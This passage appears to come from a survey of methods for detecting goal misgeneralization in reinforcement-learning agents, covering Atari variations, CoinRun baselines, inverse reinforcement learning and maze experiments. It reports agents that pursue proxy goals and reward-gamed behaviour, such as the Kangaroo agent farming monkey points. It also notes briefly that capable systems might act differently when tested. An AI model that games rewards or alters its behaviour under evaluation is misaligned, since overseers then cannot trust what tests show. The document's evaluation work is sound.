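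A frozen opponent makes a better test than an invisible one, because a network might fail against an invisible opponent just because the picture looks unfamiliar. The frozen opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball and starts again after the agent hits the ball back. Everything is still on the screen, but the opponent's height no longer shows where the ball is going. The ball is no harder to return, because the opponent can't affect its path after hitting it.

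In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain how they froze the opponent in Pong without access to the game's source code. They worked out which cells of the console's memory hold the objects' positions, and overwrote the opponent's position whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Pong stores that position in two cells and restores one of them at the next step, so they had to change the other.

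The agent's average score, measured as points won minus points lost, was 16.0 in the original game. In the altered game, where the opponent was frozen, it averaged −12.6, while random play averaged −20.1. An agent trained in the altered game from the start averaged 18.1, so the altered game was learnable.

Importance maps, a popular diagnostic, colour the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's decision. They show that an object matters, but not what the agent uses it for. Before these tests, the maps for Pong had been falsely reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent understood the game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already proposed checking interpretations of these maps by changing the state of the game itself. This is better than editing the picture, because the game still draws the screen in the normal way.

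The Pong result is strong evidence that the agent depends on the opponent's paddle, but weaker evidence that it learned a proxy goal. Its behaviour may fit the intended goal of returning the ball, with the opponent's paddle serving as an unreliable cue to where the ball will be. Or its behaviour may fit the goal of staying level with the opponent. The average scores don't distinguish between these explanations. A tester could write the second goal as a reward for keeping the two paddles level, then calculate the agent's return on that reward against a frozen opponent. A high return would support the second explanation, while erratic movement would count against it.

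The discovery also suggests that proxies can be hard to guess, since the shortcut had gone unnoticed even though Pong is among the simplest and most familiar games in the field. The researchers found it by reading a decision tree, and only then designed the tests that confirmed it.

### Score changes across Atari games

HackAtari originally offered 50 variations of 16 games. The table gives average scores for some of them. The agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The human averages come from as few as three players per game.

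| Game and change | Agent: original game | Same agent: changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People: original, then changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, frozen opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7, 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592, 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640, 726 |
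| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6, −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344, 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320, 50,000 |

The agents did worse after every change, but probably for different reasons. Pong is a clear case, because people did about as well as before and a newly trained agent did very well. The change to Boxing doesn't count as a simplification, because people also got worse.

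The results on Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are hard to interpret, though they look like the most dramatic failures. People did far better without the enemies or barrels, while even agents trained on the changed games scored nothing. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had not learned to finish the level because they had never come across the reward for doing so.

In Kangaroo, the original reward is also part of the problem. The player is meant to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing up to save it. An agent that stays at the bottom punching monkeys is doing what the reward favours, so its behaviour comes from a badly written reward, not goal misgeneralization. Removing the monkeys removes the agent's source of points.

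Blüml and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games and tested a wider range of agents, most of which other researchers had trained. Every type of agent did worse overall on about 30 variations of 17 games than on the originals. They also recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

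This is good evidence that agents can fail at tasks people find easier, but it doesn't show how often they do. The researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did worse on them. The comparison also favours people, who always played the changed version last and could learn as they went, while the agents had stopped learning. Practice may explain some of the human improvement, and the researchers suspect tiredness explains some of the decline on Ms. Pac-Man.

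The kind of change also matters. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels were barely affected by new colours, but most still struggled when the gameplay changed. A pixel-based agent that fails after a colour change may no longer recognise what it is looking at. One change moves the shields in Space Invaders by just a single pixel. A lower score after such a change shows that the policy is fragile, but by itself reveals little about what the agent was pursuing.

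Newer software allows more precise changes. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games whose rules researchers can edit directly. In Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders, whose positions are not in the console's memory. They can also train an agent for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to train a comparison agent on each altered game.

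They recommend reporting an agent's score on the original game, its score on the changed game and the difference between the two. This works well when the change doesn't affect the intended goal. But JAXtari can also alter the rewards, for instance by turning a bonus into a penalty. An agent that keeps collecting the former bonus will then lose points even if it learned the goal its designers intended, because it hasn't been told that the goal has changed.

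## Telling a wrong goal from incompetence and from chance

An agent can earn a low return on a distinguishing level because it is pursuing a proxy goal, because its skills failed in the unfamiliar level, or because the level is impossible. A high return is also ambiguous, since an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often.

### Three measurements

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked their interpretation of low returns by measuring three things for each kind of training:

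1. return on non-distinguishing levels
2. return on distinguishing levels
3. proxy return on the same distinguishing levels

A mouse lost in an unfamiliar maze and a mouse heading for the corner both miss the cheese, but only the second reliably reaches the corner. We can therefore tell a wrong goal from a lost skill by measuring the proxy return, the return the mouse would earn if reaching the corner were rewarded.

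| Return, non-distinguishing levels | Return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal, or a proxy that these levels don't separate from it |
| High | Low | High | The agent pursues the suspected proxy |
| High | Low | Low | The agent's skills failed, the levels are impossible, or the agent pursues a proxy that nobody listed |
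| High | High | High | The levels don't force a choice between the two goals |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned the task |

The row with a high return followed by two low ones could mean either incompetence or a proxy goal the testers didn't list. Testers who get this result can watch the runs to help tell which. An unlisted goal is likely if the mouse keeps going straight to the same unexpected place, and unlikely if it bumps around near its starting point.

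In the two cheese environments, all the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels. Those that did badly on distinguishing levels had high proxy returns there, so they were still skilled enough to reach the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the number of keys the mouse carried replaced the proxy return.

Keys and Chests also produced an exception to the table's last row. Agents trained only on levels with many keys did badly on the non-distinguishing levels, which have few keys and many chests. These agents had learned a version of the task but had never seen such levels. The first measurement is a fair check of skill only if the agent trained on similar levels.

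An agent's skills can fail for reasons unrelated to its goal. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that fails when they change the contrast of the image it sees.

Impossible levels are easier to handle, at least in a small maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program looks for the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese, so testers can use it to remove levels with no path before scoring. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in 200 of 256 levels, and 26 of the others have no path to it. Its success rate is 78% across all the levels but 87% across the possible ones. For the proxy return, testers should also check that the mouse can reach the corner.

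This step is still needed when scoring by regret. Every policy has a regret of 0 in an impossible level, so a mouse that wanders about gets a perfect score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the same problem for definitions of goal-directedness that compare an agent with the best possible pursuit of a goal. Under such a definition, walking about at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese if the cheese is out of reach.

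### Collecting coins by accident

The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while their right-moving script, which serves as a baseline, got it in 55.50%. A reader who overlooked the baseline might think that the agent had learned the intended goal a little more than half the time.

Suppose the trained agent seeks the coin in a share s of the levels and always gets it there, and does only as well as the script in the rest. Then

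0.5913 = s + (1 − s) × 0.5550

s = (0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550) ≈ 0.08

On these assumptions, the agent seeks the coin in about 8% of levels, not 59%. The estimate would be somewhat higher if a coin-seeking agent sometimes died on the way. If it succeeded 85% of the time, s would be about 12%. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by setting random performance at 0 and the best performance the agent's abilities permit at 1, so a clumsy agent that does its best can still score 1.

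But the true share may be zero. The script moves blindly, while the trained agent has learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it survives longer and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole difference of 3.63 percentage points. They also watched the agent play and saw it continue past coins without seeking them out.

For their baseline, Langosco and colleagues instead calculated how often a policy would hit the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. They counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. They separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck as capability failures, and measured these on levels like those in training. Armstrong and colleagues counted only whether the agent got the coin, so dying in lava and running to the wall counted equally as failures.

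Suppose that in 100 levels an agent gets the coin 56 times, runs past it to the end 24 times, and dies or gets stuck 20 times. By Armstrong and colleagues' count it missed the coin in 44% of levels, but by the other count its rate of goal misgeneralization is 24%. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the difference in baselines and considered their scoring reasonable. The two sets of figures don't conflict, but they shouldn't be compared directly.

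The invisible coin is a better baseline than a script for testing goals, provided the policy that ignores the coin is as skilled as the agent under test. A script is easier to reproduce, but an agent might beat it just by jumping better. The cleanest comparison would probably be to run the trained agent through each level twice, once with the coin visible and once without, and count how often it crosses the coin's position. The agent's skill is the same in both runs, so a consistent difference would have to come from seeing the coin.

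Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than their invisible-coin baseline, so it may have been slightly attracted to coins. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence against this. The researchers paired an ordinary CoinRun agent with an expert trained on displaced coins, and trained a controller to decide when the expert should take over. A controller given the game screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the ordinary agent's internal features called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could not have been pursuing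 it, but the controller's failure to use information about the coin doesn't prove that the information is missing.

The same experiments show how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Trinh and colleagues tried several rules for when the agent should ask for help, such as when it was unsure what to do. With every rule, the agent got more coins than it did alone. But asking at random moments worked better than the rules based on the agent's uncertainty, and about as well as those based on unusual observations. The uncertainty rules mostly had the agent ask at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

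The score of an agent trained on the test levels is a useful upper reference point, but it is not the maximum achievable. The two controllers, which had trained on the test levels, did better than the expert alone, even though the expert had also trained on such levels.

### What a difference of 3.63 points means

Even with a good baseline, a small difference may be due to the particular levels in the test. If two policies reach the coin in shares p₁ and p₂ of n independent levels each, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

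(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With Armstrong and colleagues' figures of 0.5913 and 0.5550, the results are:

| Levels per policy | Margin, in percentage points | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.7 | −6.1 to 13.3 |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | −0.7 to 8.0 |
| 50,000 | ±0.6 | 3.0 to 4.2 |

After a test on 200 levels, the trained agent could still easily be worse than the script. Even 1,000 levels, the number Trinh and colleagues used, would not be quite enough to rule out a difference of zero. A tester would need about 2,900 levels per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Fewer would be enough if both policies played the same levels and tended to succeed on the same ones.

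Armstrong and colleagues tested on 50,000 levels, so the difference is almost certainly real. But better survival skills would also produce a difference, so this result doesn't show that the agent seeks coins. The interval also accounts only for the random choice of test levels. Another agent trained in the same way might differ from this one by more than 0.6 points, and finding out would require training several.

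### Two candidate rewards from unlabelled images

Armstrong and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which is meant to help an agent recover the intended goal. The agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward information in these levels. Each data point combined two successive images with a grey bar whose shade showed the agent's action.

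The algorithm compared these unlabelled images with training images labelled as rewarded or unrewarded, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. Both fit the training images but gave different results on some of the unlabelled ones.

Armstrong and colleagues say ACE relies on diversification, which means training several models that fit the same labelled data in different ways. They describe a published method of this kind, DivDis, which trains one model with several outputs and penalises the outputs for sharing information on unlabelled data. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it produces its two candidates.

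The researchers used the two candidate rewards in two ways. A "prudent" agent pursued their average and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. For the other agent, a person could choose the correct candidate after looking at one typical high-reward image for each. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with the coin candidate as its reward and got the coin in 71.70% of levels, the best result. This result depended on a human choice, and the researchers left automatic selection for later work, although Fortune (2023) reported that the algorithm itself tests which hypothesis better explains the new data.

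They describe the best agent's lead over the script, 16.20 points, as a more than four-fold improvement on the standard agent's lead of 3.63. This ratio depends heavily on the baseline, and would be about 2.4 if the baseline were 50% and about 12 if it were 58%. The difference between the two agents, 12.57 points, is a better measure of the gain because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

Some of that gain may have come from the extra practice on levels with displaced coins. The paper doesn't include a control agent that had the same practice but was rewarded for going right, which would have shown how much. Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin in the level where the standard agent hops against the wall forever.

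### Agents and devices

Calculating the proxy return requires a suspected proxy. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization instead uses a test of whether a policy pursues any goal from a broad set. The test comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and Devices* calls a system an agent if a goal best explains its behaviour, and a device if a direct rule from inputs to outputs explains it better. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its path better than a goal of reaching the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

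The test computes two mixture probabilities for a run:

p_agt(run) = sum over goals R of p(run | R) × prior(R)

p_dev(run) = sum over devices d of p(run | d) × prior(d)

If agents and devices are equally plausible beforehand, then

p(agent | run) = p_agt(run) / [p_agt(run) + p_dev(run)]

Orseau and colleagues calculate p(run | R) by assuming that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, then averaging over every ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a mouse takes ten steps, each of which is the only best move towards a certain square. The probability of this run, given that goal, is the average of (1 − ε)^10, which is 1/11. A device that chose at random among the four directions would produce it with probability 1/4^10, or about one in a million. The real device mixture can give such a run a higher probability than that, because it includes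 rules such as "turn when there is a wall ahead".

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average. They tested the definition on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean the mixture predicted the path better.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | p(agent) |
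|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes straight to the training position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly classified the misgeneralizing policy as an agent, with odds of millions to one, and the incapable policy as a device, with odds of only about 14 to 1. The researchers scripted these paths to represent the different kinds of failure, so the result shows that the definition works on clear examples but leaves open whether it can classify the messier behaviour of trained networks. An agent that has learned to go right might be a borderline case like the thermostat, since "keep moving right and jump over obstacles" describes its behaviour about as simply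 as a goal does.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than classifying a system as either an agent or a device. Their score measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal, perhaps imperfectly, than by guessing at random. If cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the cheese goal, and a mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69.

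MacDermott and colleagues' basic score would mislead on many distinguishing levels, because it treats consistently avoiding a goal as just as goal-directed as pursuing it. If the corner is always on the opposite side from the cheese, a mouse that goes to the corner 80% of the time scores 0.19 for both goals. They mention a simple remedy, making the score negative when the agent does worse than random on the goal. The mouse would then score 0.19 for the corner and −0.19 for the cheese.

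Langosco and colleagues call their definition "practically limited" because a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. In the grid, they could include every accessible square as a possible goal, plus the moving goal itself, so nobody had to guess beforehand which square the agent was seeking. CoinRun has no such complete list, and a tester using a partial list would have to work out how a competent agent would play for each goal on it.

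## Separating proxies that predict the same behaviour

A CoinRun agent that runs past a displaced coin to the end of the level may have learned to move right or to reach the end wall. As long as the wall is solid and at the right-hand end, both goals produce the same behaviour, so testing the agent in more levels with displaced coins can't separate them. Langosco and colleagues separated them by examining the agent's internal estimates of future reward and by testing it in levels where it could walk through the wall.

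### The wall that the agent could pass through

The agent has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of each situation. Both use the same image-processing network.

The researchers recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had evidently learned to assign high value to something about the end of the level other than the coin.

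To find out what the critic's estimate depended on, the researchers drew gradient maps, which show how strongly the estimate responds to a slight change in each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This is only weak evidence, because the direction of the effect was hard to interpret. A buzzsaw, for example, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. The researchers therefore looked only at the strength of the highlighting, and they acknowledge that the coin may still affect the estimate somewhat.

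They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and continued right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. If the actor had been seeking the situations the critic rated highest, it would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The critic seems to have learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

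Even with a result of 114 out of 114, the agent might still stop at the wall about once in 40 times. If it stopped there with probability p, the chance of seeing no exception in 114 independent cases would be (1 − p)^114, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 2.6%.

The experiment is evidence against the goal of being beside the wall, but it doesn't rule out the goal of touching the wall once. An agent with the second goal would already have succeeded and could walk on without losing anything. Training can't have determined which of these goals an agent would learn, because the level always ended at the wall.

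### Why the actor and the critic differ

After each batch of play, the training algorithm compares the rewards the agent collected with the critic's predictions. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, and it moves the critic's predictions closer to the rewards that followed. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions, so the actor can behave in ways that the critic rates poorly.

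Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. This is probably because they learn different tasks. In the training levels, moving right is almost always best, so the actor mainly has to learn when to jump. The critic has to predict a discounted reward, which depends on how far away the coin is, and a tall wall on the screen is a good sign that the coin is near.

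Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, provide some support for this explanation. They trained agents on Procgen games with separate networks for the actor and the critic. Compared with the features of a shared network, the actor's features held 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken and 20% less about which training level it was in. The critic's features held 48% less information about the action and 35% more about the level. But both held more information about value than the shared features did, so the specialisation is only partial. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of their network, which may have left less room for them to specialise.

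An investigator who infers an agent's goal from a critic's estimates could therefore be wrong. In CoinRun, the estimates would have suggested that the goal was to reach the wall.

### Experimental unidentifiability

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why it may be impossible to tell which of several reward functions an agent has.

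Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, behaviour stays the same if every reward doubles or rises by the same amount. An investigator can ignore such differences.

Reward functions are experimentally unidentifiable when they would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the observer has tried. "Move right" and "stay by the end wall" were experimentally unidentifiable until the wall became permeable.

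Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding and how rewarding it is. In one layout, the agent goes to y, which is 4 steps away, instead of x, which is 11 steps away. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 and the agent stays on the square it chooses, then y must be worth at least 0.9^7, or about 48%, as much as x.

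An investigator who could build any environment would need only about 21 to measure the rewards of 100 squares to within 1% of their range. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of squares, which halves the number of candidates for the best square each time, and finds the worst square in the same way. At each remaining square, it then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows how much the square is worth. The procedure needs few environments because it can test all the squares at once.

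Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. Suppose an environment has 20 squares with 5 possible actions on each, so the reward function consists of 100 numbers. The agent's action probabilities provide only 80 independent numbers, because the five probabilities on each square must add up to 1. One environment therefore leaves 20 numbers undetermined, however long the investigator watches. A second environment that differs enough from the first can determine the rest, up to a constant added to every reward.

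### A Bayesian example

Suppose an investigator thinks an agent is equally likely to have any of three goals: moving right, staying by the end wall or getting the coin. Suppose also that the agent acts according to its goal in 95% of runs.

The investigator first moves the coin to the middle of the level, and the agent runs past it. In the next test, the coin stays there but the wall is permeable, and the agent goes through the wall. The table shows the probabilities after each test, updated by Bayes' rule, like the odds between two goals, and rescaled to add up to 100%.

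| Goal | Before the tests | Chance of running past the coin | After the moved coin | Chance of going through the wall | After the permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 33.33% | 0.95 | 48.72% | 0.95 | 94.75% |
| Stay by the end wall | 33.33% | 0.95 | 48.72% | 0.05 | 4.99% |
| Get the coin | 33.33% | 0.05 | 2.56% | 0.05 | 0.26% |

Moving the coin nearly rules it out as the goal but leaves the other two candidates equally likely. One run with the permeable wall separates them, whereas repeating the moved-coin test would only have reduced the coin's probability to 0.14%.

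Suppose a fourth possible goal is getting as far as possible from the starting point, which would produce the same behaviour as "move right" in both tests. If the investigator never thinks of it, the figures in the table stay the same, because Bayes' rule divides the 100% among the listed goals only. If the investigator had included it, with all four goals equally likely at first, "move right" and "get far from the start" would each have ended up at 48.65%. The 94.75% in the table therefore means that "move right" did much better than the two listed alternatives, but does not compare it with unlisted goals. To separate it from the fourth goal, the investigator could start the agent at the right-hand end of a level and see whether it turns back.

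The example also assumes that errors are independent between runs. If they were, each further run in which the agent goes through the wall would multiply the odds of "move right" against "stay by the end wall" by 19, and after 114 runs the odds would be extremely large. But if something about the altered level makes a wall-seeking agent go through every time, the 114 runs provide little more evidence than one.

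### Choosing the next environment by algorithm

An investigator who has a set of candidate goals and can predict the behaviour each would produce can use an algorithm to choose the next test. Amin and Singh tried this in a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Their algorithm chose the layout guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, or an approximation of that layout. After 25 layouts, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose layouts at random. With only one layout, the error was above 5 even in the best case.

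Another approach is to choose the environment with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty about the goal. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose where in a grid a demonstrator should start. An older rule, which picks the starting point where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict, kept choosing a "jail" square that the demonstrator could not leave. All actions are equally good there, so the demonstrator's choices were unpredictable but revealed nothing about its goal.

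Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment where uncertainty about the goal would do the most damage. Regret can also guide a search when there is no list of candidate goals, but their method uses the candidates. It chooses the environment θ that achieves

max_θ min_π E_R [ max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ) ]

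As before, V^R(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in environment θ when R is the reward. The expression in square brackets is the regret of π if R is the true goal. E_R averages this regret over the candidate reward functions, weighted by their current probabilities, to give the Bayesian regret. The policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the best compromise between the candidates. The algorithm picks the environment where this compromise has the highest Bayesian regret, so the criterion is called maximin Bayesian regret.

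We can apply both criteria to the CoinRun example after the first test, when the probabilities are 48.72%, 48.72% and 2.56%. For simplicity, suppose each goal assigns a value of 1 to doing what it calls for and 0 to anything else.

| Next environment | Expected information gain | Bayesian regret of the best compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in its usual place | 0 bits | 0 |
| Coin in the middle again | 0.09 bits | 0.026 |
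| Coin in the middle, permeable wall | 0.71 bits | 0.513 |

When only the coin has moved, running to the wall satisfies both likely goals, so the best compromise fails only if the agent wants the coin, which is unlikely. With a permeable wall, even the best compromise fails to satisfy one of the likely goals. Both criteria therefore select the permeable wall.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their procedure ED-BIRL, short for environment design for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a set of possible environments and a prior over reward functions, and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rounds:

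1. Draw a sample of reward functions according to their current probabilities.
2. Use the sample to estimate the Bayesian regret of the best compromise in each environment, and choose the environment where it is highest.
3. Watch the demonstrator act in that environment.
4. Update the probabilities using all the runs so far.

The last step needs a model of how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. ED-BIRL uses action probabilities proportional to e^(cQ) instead of a fixed 5% error rate. Here Q is the best return that can follow the action, and c reflects how reliable the demonstrator is. If c is 10 and two actions lead to returns of 1.0 and 0.8, the demonstrator takes the better one 88% of the time. If the returns are 1.0 and 0.5, the demonstrator takes the better one 99.3% of the time, so mistakes that lose a lot of return are rare under this model.

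ED-BIRL was tested in a maze with three goal squares, each worth 1, and strips of lava worth −1. The algorithm could move the obstacles and watched two demonstrator runs in each layout. It chose layouts that forced the demonstrator to go to an unvisited goal, so after three layouts it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Random layouts and a single fixed layout both failed to reveal all the goals, because the demonstrator kept going to the nearest one. In another version of the maze, random layouts still missed some goals after more rounds.

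The advantage was less consistent in simulated control tasks, where the researchers used an approximate version of the method. They trained new policies on the inferred rewards and tested them in unfamiliar environments, using a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Choosing the demonstration environments by regret scored 71 in a continuous maze and 69 for a swimming robot, while choosing them at random scored 53 on both tasks. Random choice did slightly better for a hopping robot (56 to 52) and a running robot (40 to 35), but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

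*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas. Its method tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses environments by information gain. In a set of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. Choosing by information gain helps most when some environments are much more informative than others. When the researchers built sets of environments that all differed from each other by a similar amount, the method ended up choosing them about equally often.

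They also found that an unsolvable maze can be informative. If walls block off every goal but leave plenty of open space, a demonstrator that wanders at random reveals that it values all reachable squares equally. Maximin regret would tend not to select such a maze, since no policy can do much better there than any other.

These methods don't require anyone to name a suspected proxy such as "move right", but they can still miss a goal. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which excludes any goal that depends on another feature. They also prove that part of the error in a new environment can come from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce that part. In the ED-BIRL mazes, for example, the obstacles moved but the goals and lava did not, so the algorithm couldn't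 distinguish whether the demonstrator valued a goal or its location. Separating those two possibilities in CoinRun would require levels with the coin in different places and candidate rewards that depend on the coin's position.

### When the demonstrator is a trained agent

Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their method for learning from human experts, whose time is expensive. They point out that observing an artificial agent takes little effort. An investigator can run a trained agent through thousands of levels and read its action probabilities directly, so saving demonstrations is less important. The computation needed to choose the environments may matter more, since in the approximate version of the method the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. It therefore often makes sense to use the method only for rival proxies that random environments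 fail to separate.

A more serious difference is that a trained agent may be incompetent in the environment the algorithm chooses. The demonstrators in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments were competent in every environment. In the discrete maze, the researchers simulated a demonstrator that acted well for the true reward in each layout, and in the control tasks they trained a separate expert for each environment. An investigator testing for a proxy goal has a single policy, trained in one kind of environment, that has to act in another.

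If an agent wants the coin but misses it for lack of skill, the failure would count as strong evidence that it doesn't want the coin under a model that assumes mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. Villin and colleagues show that when the model of the demonstrator is wrong, their method's error grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. This is reassuring if the agent is only slightly unskilled, but not if it performs far below the best. Keeping the levels easy and checking the agent's skill separately therefore matter even more when an algorithm chooses the levels.

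*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions under which experiments like Amin and Singh's can identify an agent's goal. The agent must see the whole environment, choose the best actions for its goal, and generalise perfectly to new environments. The observer must be free to design those environments. In CoinRun, the observer can do this, but the agent can't be relied on to generalise perfectly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the agent must not behave differently because someone is testing it. A small network trained on a platform game is unlikely to do so, but more capable systems could.

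An agent's behaviour also depends on what it has learned about how the environment works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a separate source of uncertainty, since different combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same actions. The permeable wall is an example. Every wall was solid in training, so an agent that wanted to stay by the wall could keep pressing right once it got there. In the test, the same habit would carry it through the wall. The agent's failure to come back is better evidence that it didn't want to be by the wall, but it is not conclusive, because the agent chose each action from the current image alone and had never learned what to do on the far side of a wall.

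## Mapping how an agent's choice changes with the position of the goal

The tests above work best if an agent pursues the same goal in every level. Some agents pursue the intended goal in some levels and a proxy in others, so a test that moves a single object can give a misleading result.

Langosco and colleagues trained one such agent in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes the agent went to the cheese, and sometimes it ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it got the cheese 71.4% of the time. Two testers who each tried one such maze would have had a 41% chance of getting opposite results.

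### Decision squares

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and its paths to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same. Mini and colleagues call the square where the paths split the decision square. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse will pick up the cheese whether its goal is the cheese or the corner.

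The researchers ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region, where it had been in training. This left 5,239 runs.

Discarding mazes without a decision square removes much of the problem of accidental pickups, which the invisible-coin baseline addresses in CoinRun. In the remaining mazes, a mouse that went straight to the corner would never get the cheese, so accidental pickups can't easily explain a success rate of 71.4%.

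### Predicting the choice from distances

Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) first reported this work in a forum post with the same title as the paper. After watching videos of the mouse, they suspected that three distances affected its choice: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner.

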